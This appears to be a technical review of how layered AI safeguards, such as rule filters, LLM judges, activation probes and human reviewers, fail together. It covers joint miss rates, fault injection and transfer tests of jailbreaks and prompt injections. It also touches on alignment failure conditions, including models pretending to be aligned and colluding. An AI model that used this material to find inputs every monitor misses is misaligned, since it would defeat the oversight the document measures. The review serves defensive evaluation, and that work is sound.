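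Estimating beta is harder than using it. Analysts of digital control systems in nuclear plants sometimes derive it from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a version in which the analyst grades eight features of a design, adds up the scores and divides by 51,000. The resulting beta ranges from 0.001 for a design with the best grade on every feature to 0.3 for one with the worst. A checklist makes the analyst's judgements explicit and comparable, but it does not measure how often anything fails. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that beta has not been measured for AI auditors, but they calculate that it could be as high as 0.46 for Kohli's panel of nine LLM judges. The range expected under IEC 61508 for diverse electronics is roughly 0.005 to 0.05.

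### Limits of ratio models

*Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, lists the assumptions behind models that use a ratio such as beta. These models assume that a ratio from one set of equipment applies to another, that the components are interchangeable, and that every cause of failure can spread through the group. They also have no way to include what an investigator learns about the cause of a particular failure. A rule filter, an LLM judge and a human reviewer are not interchangeable, so a single beta for the retailer's whole stack would mean little.

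A related method, the alpha-factor model, separately estimates how often a failure involves one component, two components, three, and so on. This avoids assuming that a shared cause always disables the whole group, but requires more data. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together.

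Tests on pairs of layers cannot establish that the joint miss rate has a floor. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations of the same data, in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and any two reviewers jointly miss 4.94%. If a common shock causes the overlap, three reviewers jointly miss 4.65% and nine miss 4.64%, so adding reviewers soon stops helping. If there is no common shock and the overlap arises because some faults are harder to catch than others, three miss 3.20%, nine miss 0.94%, and the rate keeps falling towards zero. A deployer therefore needs at least three layers, or three comparable models in a test, for the two explanations to predict different results. Even then, a small floor would be hard to distinguish from none.

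Attackers create a further problem that ordinary hardware does not have. The value of g depends on the mix of cases in the test, but a fraudster who finds one trick that defeats every layer can keep using it. That fraudster's escape probability is close to 100%, whatever the test result. For the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, Butler and Finelli share Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about validating independence by testing in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

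### Finding the causes in a real stack

A statistical model can show that something is wrong with a stack without showing where. To find the cause, a deployer can list what the layers share, look for single points whose failure would defeat several layers, and inject a fault at each one. The deployer can then examine the joint misses that remain unexplained.

#### Listing what the layers share

The inventory has to cover pairs of layers. O'Connor and Mosleh illustrate why with three pumps. The first shares its maintenance team and room with the second, but only its installation procedure with the third. A careless maintenance team could therefore disable the first and second pumps, while a faulty installation procedure could disable the first and third. Ghanem lists six dimensions on which AI systems may share a substrate, meaning the things they both depend on. The table applies these dimensions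 to the retailer.

| Dimension | What two of the retailer's layers might share | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training text, including any that an attacker has poisoned | Ask vendors to disclose overlaps; plant harmless marker texts in public sources |
| Model lineage | A base model, or a larger model that taught both | Count joint misses on a set of known cases |
| Training procedure and vendor | Safety training and evaluation tests | Compare vendors; hide which model wrote each text |
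| Tools and context | Agent software, prompts and retrieved documents | Audit the configuration; plant test injections |
| Method of checking | Reliance on learned models instead of fixed rules or proofs | Count joint misses separately for each type of fault |
| Basis of the check | The same written refund policy | Have the policy's owner review it; add cases it ought to cover |

A model from a second vendor may have a different lineage, but vendors often train on much the same public text. A fixed rule or a formal proof differs more fundamentally from a language model, although this helps only with the faults it covers.

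If a vendor won't disclose what its model was built from, Ghanem and Al-Bander would limit the credit a deployer can claim for independence, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". They also want the inventory to record what is actually running. They cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded, and gave no warning. A list of product names and version numbers would not have revealed the problem.

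#### Looking for single points of failure

For each item in the inventory, the deployer asks which layers would miss a harmful case if that item were wrong. How data reaches the layers deserves particular attention, because even a hand-written checker with no AI depends on the data it receives. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that one verification company had to exclude 82 of the 3,413 web addresses in its register because its tool might have read only part of their content. For 74 of those 82 addresses, the tool had returned exactly the maximum number of bytes it could read.

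The refund policy is another single point of failure. If it mistakenly allows refunds on goods that customers never returned, every layer can apply it perfectly and still approve fraudulent refunds. Ghanem argues that no check against a specification can reveal that the specification is wrong, so whoever owns the requirement has to find the error.

Human reviewers may also depend on earlier layers. If the retailer's agent writes the summary that the reviewer reads, a successful attack on the agent can also mislead the reviewer. Showing the reviewer the judge's verdict first can pass on the judge's errors, because people tend to adopt a machine's conclusion. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

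#### Injecting faults

The retailer can now copy its stack, change one shared component at a time and run the same known frauds before and after each change. It might cut off attachments at a fixed length, delete a clause from the refund policy or plant a false instruction in a document that several layers read. A layer that starts to miss frauds depends on the altered component. If several layers start to miss the same frauds, the retailer has found a common-mode cause.

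This experiment measures what happens once the component has failed, so the retailer needs its operating records to estimate how often it fails. Suppose that the attachment tool cuts off the text in 1% of fraudulent refunds, and that all the layers then miss the same 60% of those frauds. The fault adds about 0.6 percentage points to the joint miss rate. For two layers that each miss 10% of frauds, multiplying the miss rates predicts a joint miss rate of only 1%.

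Nobody can switch off a model's training in the same way, but the deployer can replace one layer with a model of different lineage, or with a different type of check, and count how many joint misses disappear. Ghanem proposes a more direct test for a system that checks another system's work. The tester measures how often the checker misses flaws that the other system produced, and divides this by how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio above 1 suggests that the two systems share weaknesses. Ghanem advises calculating the ratio separately for each type of fault, repeating the test whenever either model changes, and keeping the test cases secret so that an attacker cannot prepare for them. The paper reports no results from this test. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise leave a fault-injection study, with groups of reviewers of increasing size, as future work.

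#### Examining the misses that remain

Some joint misses will have no obvious cause, and people have to inspect these individually. In the earlier example, two of the retailer's layers missed the same five frauds. Suppose fault injection traces two of these misses to truncated attachments, and an experienced fraud investigator, given exactly what the layers received, recognises two more as fraud. Those two suggest that the models have a blind spot. The investigator cannot recognise the fifth, so it is probably a hard case that requires outside information. These labels are provisional, since Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that trained people share blind spots too.

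Grouping misses by similar symptoms is unreliable. Nogueira and colleagues inspected faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two programs overlooked the same 180-degree case, but one failed 231 times and the other 37. A deployer that looked only at the counts might have thought the faults were unrelated.

The exercise depends on knowing the right answer for each test case. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments that treated an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, because that rule hides every error both versions make. The retailer would repeat the mistake if it labelled the test cases with a model from the same family as its judge. Any fraud that the whole family overlooks would enter the test as a legitimate refund, so the joint miss would never appear in the results.

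### Comparing alignment techniques by argument

Researchers can also compare safeguards they cannot yet test together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) does this for seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. Most of these techniques shape a model during training instead of checking it in use, so they are not layers in the retailer's sense. They still matter for a stack because developers may have used the same technique on both an agent and the model that judges it.

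Dung and Mai compared the techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They found that three relatively cheap techniques share almost all of them. One trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Another uses ratings from an AI system that follows written principles (RLAIF). In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three could fail in these five conditions:

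- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in its training to pretend to be aligned.
- Later training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an output is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. The only condition that threatens none of the three is a cost too high for developers to accept.

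Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, have largely different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty and adjusts them. Dung and Mai argue that debate could expose a deceptive model that might fool representation engineering. Debate, however, depends on the two systems not colluding, and representation engineering does not. They recommend more research on combining the two techniques. Iterated amplification, in which a person divides a task among weaker AI systems and a stronger one learns from the result, may avoid several of the common weaknesses but is expensive. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, is also expensive, but it is the only one of the seven techniques that the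 paper considers safe from dangerous generalisation.

Dung and Mai assigned each weakness by argument, without running experiments, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They also chose which techniques and conditions to include, so a different list could produce more or less overlap. Finding a shared condition shows that two techniques might fail together, but not how likely the condition is or how often both would fail if it arose.

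Some of the paper's classifications are unsettled. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception, but they also group it with the techniques that avoid RLHF's weaknesses, which include deception. They call dangerous generalisation a key weakness of representation engineering, then omit it when they compare that technique with debate, which has the same weakness. If representation engineering does have it, the pair they recommend could still fail together if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations.

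## How often AI checks fail together

Dung and Mai had to rely on argument to compare safeguards, but a deployer can run most of the checks in its stack on the same cases and count the cases where they fail together. Yang did this for one rule layer and four LLM judges. That stack is much like the retailer's but has no classifier or human reviewer.

### One rule layer and four judges

The test set held 1,119 proposed agent actions, including commands that would expose credentials or destroy data. Of these, 560 should have been blocked, 379 were acceptable and 180 warranted only a warning. Yang left the last group out of both error rates. The actions came from three collections. The developers of the rule layer had tuned it on the first. They wrote the second after releasing the rules, but added a rule whenever one of its cases exposed a gap. The third covered cloud administration, software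 supply chains and other areas that the rules did not target. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic.

When an escalation to a human counts as a catch, the rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each missed 10.5%. The rules and Opus missed 7 of the same actions, compared with about 8 expected if their failures were independent. Opus and Haiku missed 29 of the same actions, compared with about 6 expected.

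The table gives the results under the stricter definition that Yang also used, which counts escalations as misses.

| Stack | Joint misses out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
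| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

A second judge added less than half a layer's worth of protection. The rule layer with any single judge let through fewer dangerous actions than all four judges together, but this depends on whether escalations count as catches. If they do, the four judges let through 5 actions, and the rule layer with one judge let through between 2 and 10.

Under the stricter definition, the median phi was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rule layer and a judge. This may be because the rules match strings of characters, whereas the judges are all chat models interpreting the same text. But the comparison uses only one set of rules. Yang also tried a second rule engine, the 50-pattern blocklist, but it missed so much that its scores provide almost no evidence about independence.

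### How far the result reaches

A phi near zero does not establish independence. Yang's standard for independence, set in advance, required the 90% confidence interval for a pair's odds ratio to lie between 0.5 and 2. No pair of rule layer and judge met it under the main definition. For three of the four pairs, the data were so sparse that even an observed odds ratio of exactly 1 would not have met it. All four pairs met a looser standard, a phi below 0.3, but so did two judges that plainly failed together, so meeting that standard does not establish independence either.

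The joint-miss rates are uncertain because the counts are small. With seven joint misses in 560, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. On the first collection of 129 dangerous actions, each judge caught every action that the rule layer missed, but the true joint-miss rate could still be up to about 2.8%. Pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored higher than pairs of judges on each collection, but the confidence intervals mostly overlapped until Yang pooled all three collections.

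The rule layer was also much weaker outside its own field. It missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of the first two collections and 52.9% in the third (46 of 87). In the second collection, stacks of rules and a judge beat stacks of two judges in all 12 comparisons under the stricter definition, but in the third they did so in only one.

Yang then ran the rules and three judges on 558 risky shell scripts that another research team had collected. Every layer missed most of them. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407 each. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), pairs that included the rules scored a little under 0.5, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairs that included the rules were still the closer of the two to independence, but they were no longer nearly independent.

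Nobody attacked the layers in any of these tests. Someone who knows the rules could word a harmful action so that it matches no pattern and also misleads the judges. Yang therefore warns deployers not to treat a score of nearly two layers as protection against someone looking for cases that every layer misses.

### A better layer that did not improve the stack

Yang measured what an extra layer adds to each possible group of three judges by counting the dangerous actions that the group missed and the extra layer caught. Under the stricter definition, the rule layer made 86 such catches across the four groups, and a fourth judge made 22.

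Adding a pack of rules for cloud services then cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, which a deployer testing layers one at a time would have seen as a clear improvement. But the number of additional catches stayed at 86, because the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Even the crude blocklist made 9 additional catches.

The pack even made the stack look less independent. On the third collection, the rule layer and GPT-5.5 fell from 1.96 equivalent layers to 1.71, although the number of actions they both missed did not change. The pack had removed only rule-layer misses that GPT-5.5 already caught, which lowered the joint miss rate predicted by multiplying the two layers' miss rates but left the observed rate the same. A regulator that graded stacks on independence alone would have penalised the deployer for a harmless change. This was one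 pack with fewer than twenty new catches, and other rules might well add more, but it shows that measuring a layer's own accuracy is no substitute for testing the stack.

### Escalations and silent model changes

Yang lists five conclusions that reversed with the treatment of escalations. Two concerned GPT-5.5 itself, whose apparent accuracy and weak correlation came from its escalations. The others concerned whole stacks:

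- As a fourth judge, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that the three Claude judges had missed, but 8 of those catches were escalations.
- Stacks of rules and a judge beat two-judge stacks significantly in 6 of 12 comparisons when escalations counted as catches, and in all 12 when they did not.
- The apparent benefit of pairing GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge, instead of pairing two Claude judges, halved under the stricter definition.

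"Reversed" overstates some of these changes, but in every case, counting escalations as catches had made the judge that escalated most look better than it was.

In the experiment, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the service used the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. A deployer could easily overlook this, because in 36 of the 50 the only sign was a field in the call record naming the model that had answered. The substitutions were uneven across the collections, with the older model judging 79% of the dangerous actions in the third and 32% of those in the first.

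Yang had planned to discard the verdicts of whichever version answered less often. That would have left only 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang kept both versions in the main analysis and compared them in a separate one. The rule layer correlated little with either version.

A single judge's results can change a lot between versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. In that later run, Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 acceptable actions, compared with 6 in an older run recorded as using the same version, so how the cases were presented may also matter. The pattern of overlap was steadier. In the later run, with every version fixed, two judges were equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.88 to 2.18.

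### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli claims that the votes of nine AI judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. The judges were models released in 2024 and 2025 by seven developers. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people who labelled each pair.

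All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. With independent judges of the same individual accuracy, it would have been right about 94% of the time. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. A deployer that treats a unanimous verdict as nearly certain would greatly overestimate its reliability on material like this.

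The material was unusual, however, because people often disagree about such sentences, and a majority opinion is not quite a fact. Kohli therefore looked separately at 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. It was worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes on two other collections of sentences, and 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

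Choosing judges from different developers did not make their errors independent. Kohli kept the best judge from each of the seven developers, and that smaller panel was worth 1.93 votes. Phi averaged about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest phi, at 0.60.

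Yang found a similar result for agent actions after adding a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pairing it with another judge was equivalent to having 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. Pairing it with the rule layer was equivalent to having 1.83. This evidence suggests that the retailer would gain more from a competent check of a different kind than from a second company's chat model.

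### Similar mistakes across developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison. It covers multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, as well as 20 models' ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, whereas about 13% would be expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

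These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both models fail (the joint miss rate). In a stack, two layers that both allow a fraudulent refund always give the same wrong answer, because "allow" is the only wrong answer available. The comparison is therefore better evidence about what makes models alike than about how often layers fail together.

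After accounting for other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the first leaderboard, the only one where they could check it. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Neither company had publicly stated any connection between them, so a list of vendors would not have revealed the resemblance.

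Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, their measure of similarity. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. If the trend continues, a deployer that replaces two mediocre judges with two excellent ones will have fewer misses in total, but a larger share of them may overlap.

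Similarity also affects how a judge marks the system it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still gave higher marks to models more like itself. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. The retailer should therefore check both whether its layers overlap and whether its judge is lenient with an agent built on a related model.

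### Reading a model's internal activations

A judge model's written output may leave out information that exists inside the model. Developers can look for that information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Two models might reach the same wrong verdict through different internal computations, so probes could in principle fail more independently than written verdicts.

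Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims in five datasets were true. For each of 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset, the researchers counted how often both models accepted a false claim, which is a joint miss for a check meant to stop false claims. A model that answers "true" more often will miss more false claims, so they adjusted the text verdicts so that "true" was as common among them as among the probes' verdicts.

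Written verdicts jointly missed 13.3% of false claims, and probes missed 9.1%. The probes did better because each was more accurate; their errors were no less correlated (0.28, against 0.25 for written verdicts). Multiplying the individual miss rates gives an expected joint rate of 9.3% for written verdicts and 5.4% for probes, and correlation added a similar amount to each, 4.0 and 3.7 percentage points. A second type of probe had a similar joint rate, 8.8%, but its errors were clearly more correlated than those of the written verdicts. The comparison favours probes somewhat, since Gorbett and colleagues trained them on labelled examples but used none for the written verdicts.

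They also found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but changed the joint miss rate little. With the first type of probe, correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and joint misses fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, correlation also fell, but joint misses were slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Joint miss rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a deployer would learn far more from testing its own pair than from knowing the models' families.

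*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* compared four guard models that read text with three probes that read the protected model's activations. It found that, with no attacker involved, 15 of the 21 possible pairs missed requests together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another, each probe let through 259 to 270, while the best text guard let through 153. Combining all seven monitors at the same false alarm rate let through 184, more than the best text guard alone.

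### Hard cases or a shared flaw

Overlapping misses can come from a flaw the models share, perhaps from learning the same text, or from variation in difficulty alone, as the older work on N-version programming showed. Yang tried to separate the two causes by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many other layers missed it, then comparing the judges' joint misses on equally difficult actions.

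The share of excess joint misses explained by difficulty depended on which other layers supplied the difficulty score. When the two remaining judges supplied it, the share was 53.9% with escalations counted as catches and 61.8% with escalations counted as misses. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%, although the judges had not changed. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the share, and that the unexplained remainder is not evidence of a shared flaw. A direct test of one possible flaw did not support it either. Actions that used encoding or indirect commands to conceal their purpose got past two judges together less often than comparable actions that did not, though the numbers were small.

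*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the broader objection that models seem alike largely because some questions are harder than others. It analyses 72 models on one leaderboard and 451 on another, first assuming that all questions are equally difficult and then estimating each question's difficulty. Accounting for difficulty removes much of the correlation between models and turns some strongly positive correlations slightly negative.

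Both methods estimate a question's difficulty from the mistakes of AI systems. If every developer had trained on text containing the same misconception, nearly every model would miss the question, and it would be counted as hard. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. This explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from the accuracy of independent judges when difficulty had three levels, and 13.5% when it had ten. These percentages do not measure quite the same thing as Yang's, but the contrast makes sense, because a question that is easy for people and hard for every model counts as difficult only when difficulty is estimated from AI mistakes. The retailer would want to find those cases because a human reviewer could catch them.

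Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and doubted that difficulty explained the trend they saw. They also acknowledged that they had not established what similarity causes, which would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

Errors in the answer key can also make judges appear to fail together, since two accurate judges will both be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines this for models that estimated numerical quantities. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the shared error by only 5.3%. Faulty answers were therefore not the main cause in that study, though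 shared knowledge and the nature of the questions remain possible causes.

An experiment that changes the suspected cause can settle why checks fail together, which a correlation cannot. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* identified a surface feature of wording that made both the protected model and its monitors treat a request as less harmful. When the corresponding activations inside one guard model were altered and the text was left unchanged, the guard went from flagging 26% of the indirectly worded requests that the protected model answered to flagging all of them. Retraining that guard on varied wordings raised the share it caught from 24% to 89% on requests held back from training. These results are much better evidence of a shared flaw than a high phi is, at least for those models and requests.

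### Conclusions open to a regulator

The cause of an overlap affects how to repair the safeguard, but not whether it works. If the retailer claims that 1% of frauds get past both judges and a sound test finds that 5% do, the claim is wrong, whether the extra frauds were hard to detect or the judges had learned the same mistake. A regulator can reject the claim on that evidence, but could not use it to order the retailer to buy its second judge from another company, because the overlap might remain.

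Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring the assembled stack. The measurement is essential because correlations between pairs of layers can underestimate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, and solving mathematics problems is a different task from stopping dangerous actions. Still, an error in this direction would make a stack look safer than it is, and Chen found that the error grew with the number of models.

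A regulator can also ask for evidence from cases that nobody has labelled. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models each claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they have shared an error, and a deployer can count such cases without knowing the right answers. The count is a minimum because it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which look the same as correct agreement. After the adjustment for how often models said "true", this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset. A high count from live traffic is therefore enough to show that a stack's layers fail together, but a low count doesn't rule it out.

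## Transfer tests: does an attack that beats one layer beat the others?

Layers often miss the same cases even when nobody is trying to get past them, and an attacker can increase the overlap by reusing whatever works. A fraudster who finds a message that fools the retailer's classifier will send it again, so the retailer needs to know whether its LLM judge and rule filter would stop it. A transfer attack is an input made to defeat one layer that also defeats another. A transfer test collects attacks that beat one layer and runs them, unchanged, on the others.

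### Three questions about joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the question of whether safeguards fail together is really three questions, each of which needs its own test:

- **Shared requests:** if an attacker works on each layer separately, can the same harmful request get past all of them, perhaps in different words each time?
- **Shared inputs:** does the same input, word for word, get past more than one layer?
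- **The assembled stack:** how much gets through when the attacker works against all the layers together, as deployed?

Suppose a fraudster wants a refund for a laptop they never returned. A message with a forged courier receipt gets past the classifier but not the judge, and a long story about a lost parcel gets past the judge but not the classifier. Both layers are vulnerable to the same request, but the stack would stop both messages because one layer blocks each of them. A test that recorded only which requests got past each layer, and not which messages did, would overstate the danger here.

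The stack may still be unsafe even if the tests find no shared input. The fraudster wrote each message to beat one layer, and someone who works on both layers at once may find a third message that beats both. A shared input may also fail against the full stack, because one layer can change what the next receives. If the retailer's stack removes attachments before the judge reads a message, a forged attachment that fooled the judge in a separate test may never reach it.

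If every layer receives the same input and can only accept or block it, anything that gets through the stack must also get past each layer alone. A perfect attacker would therefore never do better against the stack than against its strongest layer. Real attackers search imperfectly and partly by luck, so an attack on the full stack can succeed on requests for which an earlier, separate attack on one layer failed.

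### A test protocol

A deployer could run the test in six steps:

1. Fix the configuration of the stack, and record each layer's version, threshold and place in the order.
2. Choose a set of harmful requests and at least two classes of attack.
3. Attack each layer separately and keep the inputs that beat it.
4. Replay those inputs, unchanged, on every other layer and on the system with no safeguards.
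5. Enter the results in a transfer table, and compare them with each layer's ordinary miss rate.
6. Attack the whole stack as deployed.

Transfer tests need more than one class of attack because a layer's performance can vary widely between classes. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a filter that blocks improbable text stopped every prompt carrying a fixed adversarial suffix but none of 100 fluently worded attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen or alter prompts, found that results from single messages did not predict results from longer conversations for any of six models. It recommends testing at least one class of attack that unfolds over several turns, writing down the assumption behind each defence before testing it, and reporting cases where a defence makes attacks more successful. Every single-message defence in the study made attacks more successful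 in at least one case.

The replay without safeguards shows whether a block prevented any harm. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts on one model, but nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway because the model itself refused them.

### Reading a transfer table

Suppose the retailer tests three layers, A, B and C, and collects 100 inputs that beat A, 100 that beat B and 100 that beat C. The table uses invented numbers to show how many inputs in each set also beat the other layers.

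| Inputs collected against | Beat A | Beat B | Beat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 100 | 14 |
| C | 12 | 11 | 100 |
| Ordinary miss rate | 10% | 12% | 10% |

Of the inputs that beat A, 60% also beat B, five times B's ordinary miss rate of 12%. Only 10% beat C, the same as C's ordinary miss rate. A's failures therefore transfer to B but not to C. If the retailer already has A and can afford one more layer, C looks like the better purchase, even though B and C have similar ordinary miss rates.

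Transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. Only 25% of the inputs that beat B also beat A, so a deployer that collected attacks only against B would underestimate how much the two layers' weaknesses overlap.

The comparison with the ordinary miss rate is fair only if that rate was measured on similar attacks. If the retailer measured B's 12% on crudely worded fraud and then replayed polished attacks, B might miss more of them just because they are polished. A fairer baseline is B's miss rate on attacks of the same class that nobody aimed at A. If B missed 55% of those, the 60% in the table would show almost no transfer from A.

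The rates estimated from these counts are also uncertain. With 100 inputs, a count of 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%, and a count of 10 with a true rate of about 5% to 18%. These ranges assume that the inputs are independent. A hundred small variations on one trick would provide little more evidence than a single input.

The retailer should keep the result for every input as well as the totals, because pairwise counts do not show how many inputs beat all three layers. In the first row, that number could be anything from 0 to 10.

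### Transfer between AI models

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that many images altered to fool one network also fooled separately trained networks, including networks trained on different images. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested a combination of three detectors of such images that were not designed to work together. Images made to beat one of the detectors also beat another 96% of the time, while images made to beat that second detector beat the first only 21% of the time. Beating all three at once required alterations about 60% larger than those needed to fool a network with no detector, but people still could not see them.

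Attacks on AI agents show a similar asymmetry. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how often prompt injections that hijacked one model also hijacked others on the same tasks. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, transferred 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on the weaker DeepSeek-R1. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, found the same pattern. It suggests that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while weak models are also vulnerable to simpler attacks that stronger ones resist. The easiest way to fill a transfer table is to collect attacks only against the weakest layer, but a deployer that does this may conclude that its layers share few weaknesses.

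The same attacks tend to work on similar models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found shared weaknesses among models from the same developer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open-weight models. No pair with very similar internal representations had low transfer, but some pairs with dissimilar representations had high transfer. Similarity between two LLM judges is therefore a reason to expect attacks to transfer, but choosing dissimilar judges doesn't rule it out.

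Whether an attack transfers also depends on the software around the model. *INFUSE* (2026) took attacks that had succeeded against agents running in one program and replayed them in two others, with the model and task unchanged. Of 456, 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some failed because the new software lacked a capability the attack needed, not because a model recognised the attack. A layer may likewise appear to resist transferred attacks only because they reach it in a form that doesn't work, and an attacker could adapt them.

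Most of this research compares whole models, not the layers of one stack, so deployers can use it to decide where to look for transfer but not to fill in their own tables.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all three questions on one stack. They protected two open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, with seven safeguards and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, repeating the attacks three times. Two safeguards were filters that looked for improbable or unusual text. A guard model classified prompts and answers as safe or harmful, and two probes read the protected model's activations. A priming prompt reminded the model to refuse harmful requests. The seventh safeguard, an aggregator, had the model answer several slightly altered copies of each prompt and followed the majority. The attacker knew which safeguard it faced.

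Both chat models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters, which makes them old and small by 2026 standards. The experiment tested only single messages asking for harmful content, with no agents or planted instructions. Its percentages do not apply to a current commercial stack, but the measurement problems it exposed would arise there too.

#### The same requests

To test whether the safeguards failed on the same requests, the researchers ran an automated search for fluent attack prompts against each safeguard separately and calculated phi between the lists of requests that succeeded. On Vicuna, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. Taken alone, those values suggest that the safeguards share many of the same weaknesses.

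Repeating the same attack with no safeguard gave a similar figure. Any two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with phi averaging 0.62 and ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. The highest phi for a pair of safeguards, the two probes, was only 0.026 above that average. No pair of safeguards had failures that were detectably more correlated than the successes of two runs on the unprotected model.

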